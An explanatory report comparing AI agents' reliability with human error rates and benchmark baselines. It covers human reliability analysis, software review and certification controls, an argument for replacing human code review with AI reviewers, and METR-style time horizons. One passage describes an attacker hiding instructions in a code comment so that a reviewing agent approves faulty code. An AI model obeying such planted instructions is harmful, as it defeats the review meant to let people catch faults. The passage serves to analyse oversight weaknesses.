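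The International HRA Empirical Study had teams of analysts predict how nuclear operating crews would handle simulated emergencies, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, and then compared the predictions with what the crews did. Bell and Williams cite the study to support their view that HEART's quick assessments broadly correlate with known data and are as informative as those from more complicated methods. In a follow-up study in the United States, teams that applied the same method to the same events still produced considerably different estimates. Chandler and colleagues had earlier examined HEART's instructions and rated its reproducibility as low, because two analysts can easily choose different generic tasks for the same job.

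### Error rates measured in offices

Estimating error rates for clerical work takes less of this guesswork, because researchers can compare what a clerk typed with the original form. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza et al.) pooled the results of 93 papers on medical studies. When one person typed data from a form into a computer, about 0.29% of fields were wrong. When two people typed the same data separately and someone resolved the differences, 0.14% were wrong. When staff had to find the information in patients' medical records and copy it out, the rate was 6.57%.

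Finding the right information in a record produced more than 20 times as many errors as typing it. A medical record may give two dates for one diagnosis, or describe a symptom without naming it, so the person has to decide what belongs in the field. If a seller describes an agent's work as "data entry" when it involves reading customers' emails and deciding what they want, the 6.57% error rate is probably the fairer comparison.

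Double entry had about half the error rate of single entry. One might expect a larger improvement, since two typists would have to make the same mistake in the same field. Both may have misread the same bad handwriting, as THERP's dependence rule would suggest, or the people resolving differences may have chosen the wrong version. The two rates also come from different sets of studies, so they don't measure how much a second typist reduces errors in any one office.

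Error rates in spreadsheets are higher. Panko's *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* reports that people make errors in at least 1% of formula cells, even when they work carefully. If errors are independent, a 1% error rate gives a spreadsheet with 100 formulas a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Panko also collected audits of 113 spreadsheets that organisations were using, and the auditors found errors in 88% of them.

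The table puts these measurements beside some of the tabled values from HRA.

| Work | Error rate | Counted per | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing data from a form, one person | 0.29% | Field | Garza and colleagues |
| Typing data from a form, two people | 0.14% | Field | Garza and colleagues |
| Copying data out of medical records | 6.57% | Field | Garza and colleagues |
| Writing spreadsheet formulas | 1% or more | Formula cell | Panko |
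| Routine, highly practised task | 2% | Task | HEART |
| Restoring a system by following procedures | 0.3% | Task | HEART, in Bell and Holroyd |
| Passing on safety-critical data by voice | 0.6% | Task | NARA, in Chandler and colleagues |
| Routine check of plant status | 3% | Task | NARA, in Chandler and colleagues |
| Interpreting a complex pattern of alarms | 20% | Task | NARA, in Chandler and colleagues |

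HEART's 2% error rate for a routine task is about seven times the measured rate of 0.29% for typing a field. If the task is a whole form with ten fields, though, the chance of getting at least one wrong is 2.9%, which is close to HEART's figure. HEART's instructions don't specify how much work counts as one task, so a seller could justify either comparison.

### Using these rates to judge agents

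Data entry is the clearest case in which a buyer could compare an agent with people. Both can work from the same forms, each field is an opportunity for error, and a checker can mark the results without knowing who produced them. The buyer can measure its own clerks on its own forms, so it doesn't need HEART or the pooled medical figures, and it can use published rates to check whether the result is plausible.

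The buyer would still have to decide which clerk to use as the reference human. In the refund example, an experienced clerk with enough time has an error rate of 2%, and a hurried newcomer 9.6%. An agent with an error rate of 5% is better than the newcomer and worse than the experienced clerk. If hurried newcomers enter the office's refunds, comparing the agent with them shows whether it would reduce errors there. The comparison doesn't show that the agent is good at the job, because the office might reduce errors more by giving its clerks more time.

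Scripted operations are also suitable, as long as the script covers what the agent will encounter. An agent that restarts a failed service from a written procedure has a fixed list of steps, and a log can show which ones it got wrong. But a list of steps works best for finding steps that were skipped or done badly. Bell and Holroyd report that critics fault early methods such as THERP and HEART for neglecting errors of commission, in which someone takes a wrong action rather than omitting the right one. An agent that completed every step but also deleted a folder it had no reason to open would still get a perfect score on the script.

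ATHEANA, a later method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, deals with this better. Analysts look for situations likely to provoke unsafe actions, then multiply the probability of each situation by the probability of an unsafe action in it and the probability that nobody corrects the action in time. Suppose that 2% of customers' forms contain two conflicting addresses, that an agent picks the wrong one 30% of the time, and that later checks miss half of those cases. The agent would then send 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.3%, of all parcels to the wrong address. Chandler and colleagues consider ATHEANA's estimates hard to reproduce because experts have to supply all the probabilities. With an agent, a tester could measure the 30% by giving it several hundred conflicting forms, though it is harder to think of the situations in advance.

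HRA is much less useful for open-ended design and programming. HEART's value of 0.16 for a complex task requiring comprehension and skill would apply to both an afternoon's repair of a difficult bug and a year-long project, so it doesn't support a seller's claim that people fail at such work 16% of the time. An assessor who divided the project into ten complex tasks, each with an independent 16% chance of failure, would get an 83% chance that at least one fails. Programmers usually work out the steps as they go, so there is no fixed list to show which division is right.

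HEART's adjustments don't transfer to agents either, even for simple tasks. Bell and Williams propose multiplying a person's error rate by 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep, by 1.16 for every ten years of age after 25, and by up to 2.4 for the time of day, with people least reliable at around three in the morning. None of these has a clear meaning for an agent. Unclear performance standards, which have a maximum multiplier of 5, could plausibly affect an agent too, but that multiplier describes how people respond to them. An agent might cope better, or it might guess confidently where a clerk would ask a supervisor.

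A tester could work out multipliers for an agent by changing one condition at a time. If the agent gets 1% of fields wrong with clear instructions and 4% wrong with vague ones on the same forms, its multiplier for vague instructions is 4. The tester could then try long documents, contradictory records and unfamiliar form layouts. The multipliers would apply only to that version of the agent and that kind of form, so the tester would have to remeasure them after an update.

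## How organisations control software errors without licensing individuals

Programmers write the software that runs banks and shops without a state licence, and nobody knows their individual error rates. Their employers assume that any programmer will sometimes be wrong, and arrange the work so that one person's mistake rarely reaches a customer. An organisational control is a rule or mechanism that does this, such as review, testing or staged release. A company can apply the same controls to a coding agent, but some of them depend on the author being human.

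### One change on its way to customers

Suppose a programmer at an online shop has to change how the site calculates refunds. She can edit her own copy of the code, but she can't alter the live site or read customers' card details. These restricted permissions limit the damage she could do by accident or on purpose, and the damage a thief could do with her password.

When she has finished, a colleague reviews the change before it joins the main code. The colleague may notice things she can't, such as a misreading of the refund policy, and afterwards two people understand the code instead of one. Automated tests then run the new code on cases with known answers. They are good at catching changes that break existing features, such as refunds to gift cards, but they can't cover a case nobody thought of.

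Separation of duties means nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. The shop's release system rejects any change that only its author has approved. A programmer who wanted to send refunds to her own bank account would need an accomplice, so this control addresses fraud as well as error.

The shop then releases the change to 1% of its customers. If the shop handles 100,000 refunds a day and the new code gets one in 20 wrong, a full release would produce 5,000 wrong refunds on the first day. The staged release would produce 50, which is enough for somebody to notice. Staged release works less well for rare faults. If the code gets only one refund in 10,000 wrong, the shop can expect one error every ten days at the 1% stage, and will probably move to a full release before seeing any.

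Monitoring software alerts an engineer when the live site produces an unusual number of errors. The engineer can roll back the change, restoring the previous version without first working out what went wrong. Rollback reduces how long a fault affects the site but doesn't recover money the shop has already paid out. Afterwards, the team holds an incident review to work out how the fault got past each control and what would stop a similar one.

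Some faults get past every control. Woodruff (2026) summarises Microsoft's account of one that led to an outage in November 2026 in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*. In July, Microsoft had shipped a fix to the servers in front of Microsoft 365, its office software. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain type of load, and it ran worldwide for more than three months before the outage. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved. A staged release could have exposed the bug only if that load had occurred during an early stage.

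### Does code review reduce defects?

Researchers have long studied code review. Fagan's inspections at IBM, which he described in 1976, had six stages: planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that these inspections could take up to 3% of a project's total effort. Most companies now use a lighter version in which one or two colleagues read the changed lines on a screen and leave comments.

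*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) notes that earlier research showed reviewers find defects effectively and efficiently. But counting these defects doesn't show how many fewer reach users, because testing might have caught them later. Researchers have therefore looked for a link between how a team reviews its code and how many defects appear after release.

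Several studies have found a link between code review and software quality. They usually measure coverage, which is the share of changes that were reviewed, and participation, which is how much discussion the changes received. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that Thompson and Wagner linked higher coverage and participation to fewer reported issues and fewer security issues. Other studies it covers found that defects after release were more likely when reviewers had little reviewing experience or didn't know the project well. Components with low coverage or participation were also more likely to have certain design flaws, though this varied between projects.

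All of these are correlations, and a team that reviews every change probably tests more carefully too. One of the best-known results also failed to replicate. McIntosh and colleagues had found that review participation affected defects after release. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* repeated the analysis on their data and on data from Google's Chrome browser. Adding review measures barely improved a model that already predicted defects from a component's earlier defects, size and number of authors.

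This doesn't show that review is useless. Suppose reviewers spend most of their time on the components they know to be fragile, and each review removes half the defects there. Those components could still have more defects after release than the rest, so heavy review would appear to do nothing, or even cause harm. A company could settle the question by releasing a random selection of changes without review, but it would have to accept whatever those changes broke.

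It is also doubtful that reviewers catch the most serious faults. Monperrus cites a Microsoft study by Bacchelli and Bird in which finding defects was a main reason for reviewing, but most comments were about style, small improvements or what the code's author had intended. Czerwonka and colleagues, also writing about Microsoft, argue in "Code reviews do not find bugs" that reviews do not find deep errors of logic. A company that wants a figure for review in its formula for escaped defects therefore has to measure its own, and should do so separately for serious faults.

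### Turning the process into a standard

Some industries require controls like these by law or by contract. The table shows three of the regimes.

| Regime | What it covers | How the requirements vary | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Five levels, from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety) | Aviation authorities |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Three classes, according to how badly a failure could hurt someone | Medical device regulators |
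| SOC 2 | A service company's controls over its systems and customers' data | The audit always covers security, and the company chooses whether to add categories such as availability or privacy | An independent accounting firm |

Engineers estimated the reliability of aircraft hardware statistically, but found that they couldn't do this for software that controls flight. In 1982 an industry body, the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, published DO-178, a standard for developing such software, as an alternative to statistical estimates. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepted it that September. DO-178 required the most rigorous development process only for the most critical software. A 1992 revision increased the number of criticality levels from three to five and let developers revise the design as they went. Another revision, DO-178C, made minor updates in 2011. At the higher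 levels, someone other than the developer has to carry out some of the checks.

IEC 62304 adapts IEC 61508, a general safety standard whose drafters also concluded that software risks can't be quantified, as Choi explains in his article on software as a profession. Under IEC 62304, Class A software can't injure anyone if it fails, Class B software could cause a minor injury, and Class C software could cause death or serious injury.

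In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes its own controls and the auditor checks them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period of months. If a company promises that a second person approves every change, the auditor might sample 40 changes and check that each has a recorded approval. The auditor can see from the records that the approvals happened, but not whether the approvers read the code.

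### Choi's objection

Choi's criticism of software standards in general centres on the same gap. A bridge builder has to follow approved methods of placing and curing concrete, and these methods reliably produce sound concrete. Software standards check that a team has completed each stage of development but do little to control how well the team does the work. DO-178B, the 1992 version, gives no set guidance on how much planning each round of revision needs. A team that questions pilots for three weeks about what the software should do and a team that discusses it for an hour can both document a planning stage.

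Choi's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Flight-control software pushed two new aircraft into dives, killing 189 people in one crash and 157 in the other. The software relied on a single sensor with a poor record. Late in the design, Boeing had given the software more control over the aircraft without telling regulators or airline pilots. Boeing maintained that it had complied with the certification process. Choi writes that the ease of expanding the software's role without full recertification was arguably a feature of the DO-178 framework.

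The first argument for process standards is that there is nothing better to check before a product is in use. Choi cites a calculation that a program with just 25 if-then statements in a row can have 33.5 million possible paths, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of the paths through a real system. But a stricter process isn't obviously the answer. In 1985 the US military began requiring contractors to document that they had fully specified their software before building it, which led to long delays and abandoned projects. Tests at the end were also unlikely to reveal a requirement that the planners had missed at the start.

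Some of the paperwork also helps inspectors find errors. DO-178B requires developers to link every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and every line of code to a requirement. An inspector who follows these links can find requirements that nobody implemented and code that nobody asked for. Unneeded code can be dangerous. Choi cites the explosion of an Ariane rocket, which investigators traced to software that wasn't needed.

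Aviation's safety record is the best evidence for the standard. Choi cites 2015 research finding that software developed under DO-178B had not caused any crash that destroyed an aircraft, and had contributed significantly to only a small number of accidents. Choi calls this a streak of luck and suggests that either pilots and well-designed hardware have compensated for the software's faults, or companies have voluntarily been more cautious than the standard requires, as Airbus has. Even if both explanations are true, the standard could still be useful, since no large airline industry has operated without one for comparison. But if Choi is right about voluntary caution, a less careful company could produce the same documents and have a much worse safety record.

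The 737 MAX also shows that checking code against its requirements, as such standards do, can't reveal that the requirements themselves are dangerous. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whom Choi cites, wrote that most safety-related software errors come from the requirements rather than the coding. A coding agent that followed its instructions perfectly would still produce dangerous software if those instructions were dangerous.

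### The FDA's attempt to approve companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further and considered giving its approval mainly to the company. It usually reviews each medical product, which is awkward for software that changes every few weeks. In 2017 it launched the *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* to test clearing products based partly on how much it trusted their manufacturer.

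The model had four parts, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* The FDA would appraise the organisation, decide whether a particular product needed a review before sale, carry out a shorter review if it did, and then check how the product performed in real use. The last part matters most for the comparison with driving, because the FDA would have assessed results as well as process.

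The pilot ended in September 2022 because the FDA lacked the legal power to continue. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, the agency conceded that it could not create the programme as originally planned without new authority from Congress. McCarty (2022) had reported that May, in *FDA’s software pre-cert program to advance only incrementally*, that the legislation then under discussion contained no such authority.

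The pilot therefore produced little evidence that appraising companies works, though it didn't show that it fails. Brendan O'Leary, who led the FDA's digital health centre at the time, said that companies that had invested in automated testing and release could fix problems faster, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances*. This supports rollback and frequent small releases, but it concerns how quickly companies repair faults, not how many they release. The software researcher Derek Jones (2022), in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program* (a slip for FDA), complained that the final report seemed to contain no key findings, although the agency had identified 250 metrics. These metrics are of little use to a regulator who doesn't know which of them predict harm to patients.

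### When the author is an agent

Restricted permissions, automated tests and rollback work much the same way whoever wrote the code. Review and separation of duties, however, depend on three assumptions about people that may not hold for an AI agent.

The first is that authors work at human speed. According to Monperrus, developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code. If agents doubled the number of changes and each took as long to review as before, the same developers would spend 20% to 30% of their hours on review. At five times the volume, they would spend 50% to 75%, and they would probably start to skim well before then. More changes would also complicate staged release. If errors appear while one change is at the 1% stage, an engineer knows which change to roll back, but with 50 changes there at once, she has to work out which one caused the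 errors.

Companies also expect whoever writes a change to answer for it. An engineer can explain in an incident review why she wrote it that way, and she has a reputation to protect. A company can rewrite an agent's instructions after an incident, but it still needs a person to take responsibility. The rule that someone other than the author must approve a change therefore becomes ambiguous when an agent writes the code. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves the result herself, the company could tell an auditor that the author and the approver were different. But only one person has reviewed the change, and if she misunderstood the company's refund policy when she wrote the request, she will probably misunderstand it again when she reviews the code.

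A second reader is valuable because two people don't usually make all the same mistakes. A reviewing agent built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may repeat many of its mistakes, like a human checker who relies heavily on the author's judgement.

### The argument for dropping human review

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, accepts much of this and concludes that having people review agents' code is a dead end. He argues in his June 2026 paper that agents can meet every goal of code review more cheaply. Agents write code faster than people can read it, and the code looks plausible even when it is wrong, so human approval becomes a formality. He proposes that independent agents review most changes and call in a person only when they are uncertain or the risk is high.

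He presents no new experiment and relies on earlier evidence, much of it from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. He says the best agents now solve more than 80% of its tasks. That is good evidence that agents can repair faults, but in SWE-bench someone has already described the problem, and a repair counts if it passes the project's tests. A reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has described and that the tests may have missed.

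Monperrus also cites studies of automated review. In one, a 2022 model called CodeReviewer wrote comments at least as good as those of trained human reviewers on a significant part of the test set. Another found that automated reviewers detect the same categories of defect as people do, but this doesn't show that they detect the same share of each. Monperrus applies different standards to the two kinds of reviewer, since he criticises people for missing deep errors of logic but credits agents for writing comments as good as people's. If human reviewers rarely find deep errors, an agent that only matches them will rarely find them either.

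His evidence that people rubber-stamp agents' code is weaker still, because it consists of the 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which predates coding agents by years. His prediction may well be right, though, since reviewers with too much to read have an obvious reason to skim.

Monperrus acknowledges several problems. A model may approve faulty code without expressing doubt, where an unsure person would usually say so. An agent may miss the kind of security flaw that similar models tend to write. An attacker can hide instructions in a code comment that make a reviewing agent approve the code, and he says nobody has a complete defence against this. There is also no named person to hold responsible when an approved change causes harm. His main remedies are to use several agents, possibly built on different models, and specialised models for security. These might work, but he gives no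 figures for how often different models miss the same fault, and models trained on much of the same public code could make many of the same mistakes.

Woodruff's proposal is more moderate than his paper's title. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code, and let agents approve routine work such as bug fixes and small features. Like DO-178, this matches scrutiny to consequences, and it is a sensible answer to the problem of volume. However, deciding which changes are routine is difficult. Microsoft's faulty change in July was a bug fix, so it might have qualified for approval by an agent alone. On the other hand, Woodruff believes that people had written, reviewed and tested the software behind that outage in the traditional way, and they missed the bug.

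Before adopting the proposal, a company could test it on its own code by having agents and people review the same changes separately, then comparing the serious faults each missed, including those that surfaced months later. Monperrus makes a good case that mandatory human review of everything won't last, but the claim that agents can replace it without letting more faults through still needs a published comparison of this kind to support it.

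### What Amazon did and didn't change

Reports in early 2026 seemed to show Amazon moving in the opposite direction. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that its website had four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the Financial Times then reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. An internal document had listed such changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them.

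Amazon denies that it introduced a new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an out-of-date internal wiki, and none involved AI-written code. The requirement is therefore disputed and is poor evidence that Amazon found agents less reliable than people.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" with temporary extra checks on changes to the most important parts of its retail business. The reset covered about 335 systems, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. If the extra checks applied to every change to those systems, Amazon could have tightened its controls without making a rule specifically about AI, which may explain part of the disagreement.

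In December 2025, an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, interrupted a service at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, and said the incident affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon has acknowledged that it then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, but The Stack points out that it didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

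Even by Amazon's account, a control failed. Correct permissions would have prevented either a careless engineer or a careless agent from causing the interruption. Amazon similarly admitted, in its statement about the March incidents, that its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. The two incidents are better evidence about Amazon's permissions and safeguards than about whether Kiro is as competent as an engineer.

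### Whose competence the controls certify

Certificates for these controls apply to products or organisations. An aviation authority approves software as part of an aircraft, and a programmer who worked on it can't take that approval to her next job. A SOC 2 report describes a company's controls during a particular period. Precertification would have applied to a manufacturer. None of these gives a buyer a reason to trust the same programmer, or the same agent, under weaker controls.

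A seller can blur this distinction without stating anything false. A clean SOC 2 report gives a coding-agent company's customers some reason to trust it with their data, but the report doesn't cover the quality of the code the agent writes. Similarly, if a bank has used an agent for a year without a serious failure, the agent has worked in combination with the bank's reviewers, tests and release stages. Another customer can expect the same result only if it has similar checks.

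Amazon now appears to judge its engineers partly in this way. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that the company revised its guidelines for engineers in November 2026 to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. That is a reasonable way to run a company, because customers don't care who or what wrote the code. But results for customers, like escaped defects, depend on the company's checks as well as on the engineer or agent.

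## Which human AI agents are compared with in benchmarks

A company's own results reflect both an agent's ability and that of the people and tools that check its work. Benchmarks measure what the agent can do alone by scoring its work on a fixed set of tasks. But a score of 60% doesn't show whether a person would have done better, so some researchers also pay people to attempt the tasks. The researchers have to decide whom to recruit, how to pay them, how much time to allow, which tools to permit, and what to do when someone fails. Each decision affects the human baseline, sometimes enough to change whether the agent scores above or below it.

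### How METR timed professionals

One of the best-documented human baselines for software work comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes 170 tasks in three sets. The 66 shortest tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take people seconds. Another 97, from a set called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours, and include converting data between formats and fixing a subtle bug in a machine learning library. The last seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are eight-hour machine learning research problems.

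METR's employees did the shortest tasks, and contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity did the two sets of longer tasks. The contractors had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. An appendix gives the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts, which would make the success rate about 62%, apparently because it counts only HCAST.

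Their pay may be part of the reason. On HCAST, METR paid bonuses for finishing tasks and for finishing them faster than others. A contractor who got stuck could expect to earn more by guessing, or by giving up and starting another task. Kwa and colleagues suspect that many failures resulted from this scheme rather than a lack of ability. An hourly wage with no bonus would probably have produced more successes and longer completion times.

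The two sets also had different rules on time and tools. HCAST contractors had a target score and could not use AI tools, while RE-Bench contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could and were allowed to use AI. An agent "succeeds" on RE-Bench if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The AI tools probably raised that average, making it harder for agents to succeed.

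The times recorded for humans also include work that has little to do with a task's difficulty. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore include only a few minutes of programming.

METR had no usable human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated how long the work would take. Such estimates can be very inaccurate. In SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench benchmark, annotators estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR gave contractors four of the repairs labelled as taking under 15 minutes, and the repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

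### What a 50% time horizon measures

METR uses the human times to summarise each model in one figure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability, which is 50% when t equals h. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the study, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

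o3's 50% horizon of 110 minutes means that it should succeed about half the time on tasks from these sets that take skilled people about that long. It doesn't mean that o3 worked for 110 minutes at a time, or that it could do anything a person can do in 110 minutes. Models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which would put o3's at roughly 18 to 28 minutes. If the ratio is five, the curve implies that o3 would still fail about one in nine of the tasks that take people ten minutes. A buyer who wants to stop checking an agent's work needs higher success rates. Extending the same curve to 95% gives a horizon of less than four minutes, although Kwa and colleagues say they have too few tasks to measure horizons at such rates.

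The human side of the comparison is also unusual because METR uses only the times of successful attempts. It rates each task by their geometric mean, which gives less weight than an ordinary average to one very slow attempt. Suppose four people attempt a task, and two finish in an hour while the other two give up after four hours. The task is rated at one hour if only the successes count and at two hours if all four attempts do. Even two hours is too short, since two of the people never finished. An agent that solved the task would be credited with one or two hours' work, depending on whether researchers counted the failed attempts.

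Kwa and colleagues dropped failures partly because working out how the chance of success rises with time would have taken many more attempts. They also thought that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. They accept that dropping failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so understates what models can do. The effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

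METR bases its human comparison on skilled contractors' successful attempts, but counts all of the models' failures. Kwa and colleagues also tried measuring people the way they measure models. The human horizon came out at about an hour and a half, even though METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task. By that measure, o3 had already overtaken the contractors. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of the pay scheme, and warn against comparing it directly with the models' horizons. They are probably right, but this leaves the study without a usable human success rate, so a horizon of any length can't show that a model is as reliable as a person.

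The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A program scores each one, none involves working with other people, and a single mistake seldom does much harm. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the agent works. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, and they estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. For each additional kind of messiness, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than expected for a task of that length. Agents were improving just as fast on the messier tasks, so they may reach the same success rates on those tasks, only later. But a horizon measured on tidy tasks overstates what an agent can do on messy ones today.

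Newer models have since come close to the limit of what METR can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Extending the range would take a lot of human labour. If a task takes 40 hours and half of all attempts fail, timing four successful attempts would take about 320 hours of work. Twenty such tasks would take 6,400 hours, compared with 2,529 hours for the entire original study.

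### Contractors and maintainers

Familiarity with the code made the largest difference of any condition METR examined. METR gave a handful of real issues from one of its own code repositories to both the repository's maintainers and outside contractors.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
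| 9-2 (slightly different version) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. A score of 0.25 means the maintainers would have required changes before accepting the work, so on issue 8 the contractor was slower and also produced worse work. Four issues are too few to give a reliable ratio, but the gap is too large for chance differences between individuals to explain.

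The agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet no model completed it in about 30 attempts. From the maintainer's time alone, a reader would have expected the models to complete it easily. But the contractors and the models struggled for different reasons, as contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but lost track of how the parts of the project fitted together.

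Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, multiplying every human time by some number multiplies the horizon by the same number. If maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on all of METR's tasks, o3's 110-minute horizon would shrink to between 6 and 22 minutes. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because METR chose tasks that need little background knowledge. For work on a company's established product, though, the time horizon is a better measure of how an agent compares with a new contractor than with the employee who already maintains the code.

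### Top ten, middle or bottom

Even if everyone works under the same conditions, researchers still have to choose whose results to use. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AI models with people at reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. It used two challenges, RPC and Secrets, that 48 people had attempted in an earlier study. Each answer earns up to seven points for what the analyst has understood, such as how the program encrypts its files. Each model attempted each challenge five times.

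Doria and colleagues ranked the people on each challenge by points earned per unit of time and made the top ten their main reference group. The table gives average scores out of seven.

| Group or model | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Three frontier agents, average | 5.20 | 5.07 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
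| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

On RPC, the frontier agents scored 1.5 points less than the top ten people, 1 point more than the middle group and 3.5 points more than the bottom ten. The average of all 48 people works out at 4.2. Frontier agents beat the average participant but fell well short of the experts, so a company and a critic could truthfully describe the same result in different ways.

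Doria and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to decide whether agents matched the top ten. An ordinary significance test looks for a difference between two groups, but finding none doesn't show that they are equal, because a small study can miss a large gap. A non-inferiority test assumes that the agents are worse by at least a chosen margin, here one point, unless the data rule that out. On RPC, the agents were 1.5 points behind, and the lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval was 2.21 points behind, which is more than one point, so they failed. On Secrets, they were 0.43 points behind and the lower end was 0.92 points behind, so they passed.

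The choice of margin matters as much as the choice of people. With a margin of 0.9 points, the agents would have failed on Secrets as well. Doria and colleagues chose one point because it corresponds to one item on the marking scheme, and even strong analysts sometimes miss one. That margin is reasonable for a research comparison, but it may be too generous for a particular job, where the missed item could be the security flaw that the client hired the analyst to find.

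Results for a group of agents can be as misleading as results for a group of people. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed the test on both challenges, but Gemini 2.5 Pro failed both, which lowered the average for the three frontier models. Kimi K3, an openly available model outside the frontier group, also passed both. A buyer uses a single model, so the individual results are more relevant than the average.

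The method of picking the top ten has two flaws. Ranking by speed may have excluded slow, thorough people who earned all seven points, which would make the baseline too low. Doria and colleagues also used the same attempts to pick the ten and to set the baseline. Some of the ten probably did unusually well on those attempts and would do worse on a fresh challenge, which would make the baseline too high. Testing the top ten again on a third challenge would have avoided the second problem.

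### The best attempt and the worst

Programmers' performance varies so much from one attempt to the next that it matters a great deal which attempt researchers use as the baseline. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of a researcher's judgement, the ability to design useful experiments and interpret the results, on eight machine learning problems. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

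Taking the best of several attempts raises the human score that a model has to beat, and hiring more people raises it further. Suppose an expert's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. One expert scores 50 on average, the better of two scores 67, and the best of three scores 75, even though the experts' ability is the same in each case. Each model's score, by contrast, is the average of its six attempts per problem.

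Jaffe and Sherburn also paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant research beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments, but they didn't have to write code, because the same AI agent carried out the experiments designed by humans and models. This separates judgement from coding skill. It also makes the reference human an expert with an AI programmer, which may soon be more realistic than an expert without one.

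Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the expert baseline needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For Claude Fable 5.1, the ratio was 1.68 on the seven problems it did not refuse, but the interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts. Because the baseline is demanding, the Opus 5.5 result is strong evidence about this one skill. It is much weaker evidence about research as a whole, since Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and chose ones with quick, clear feedback.

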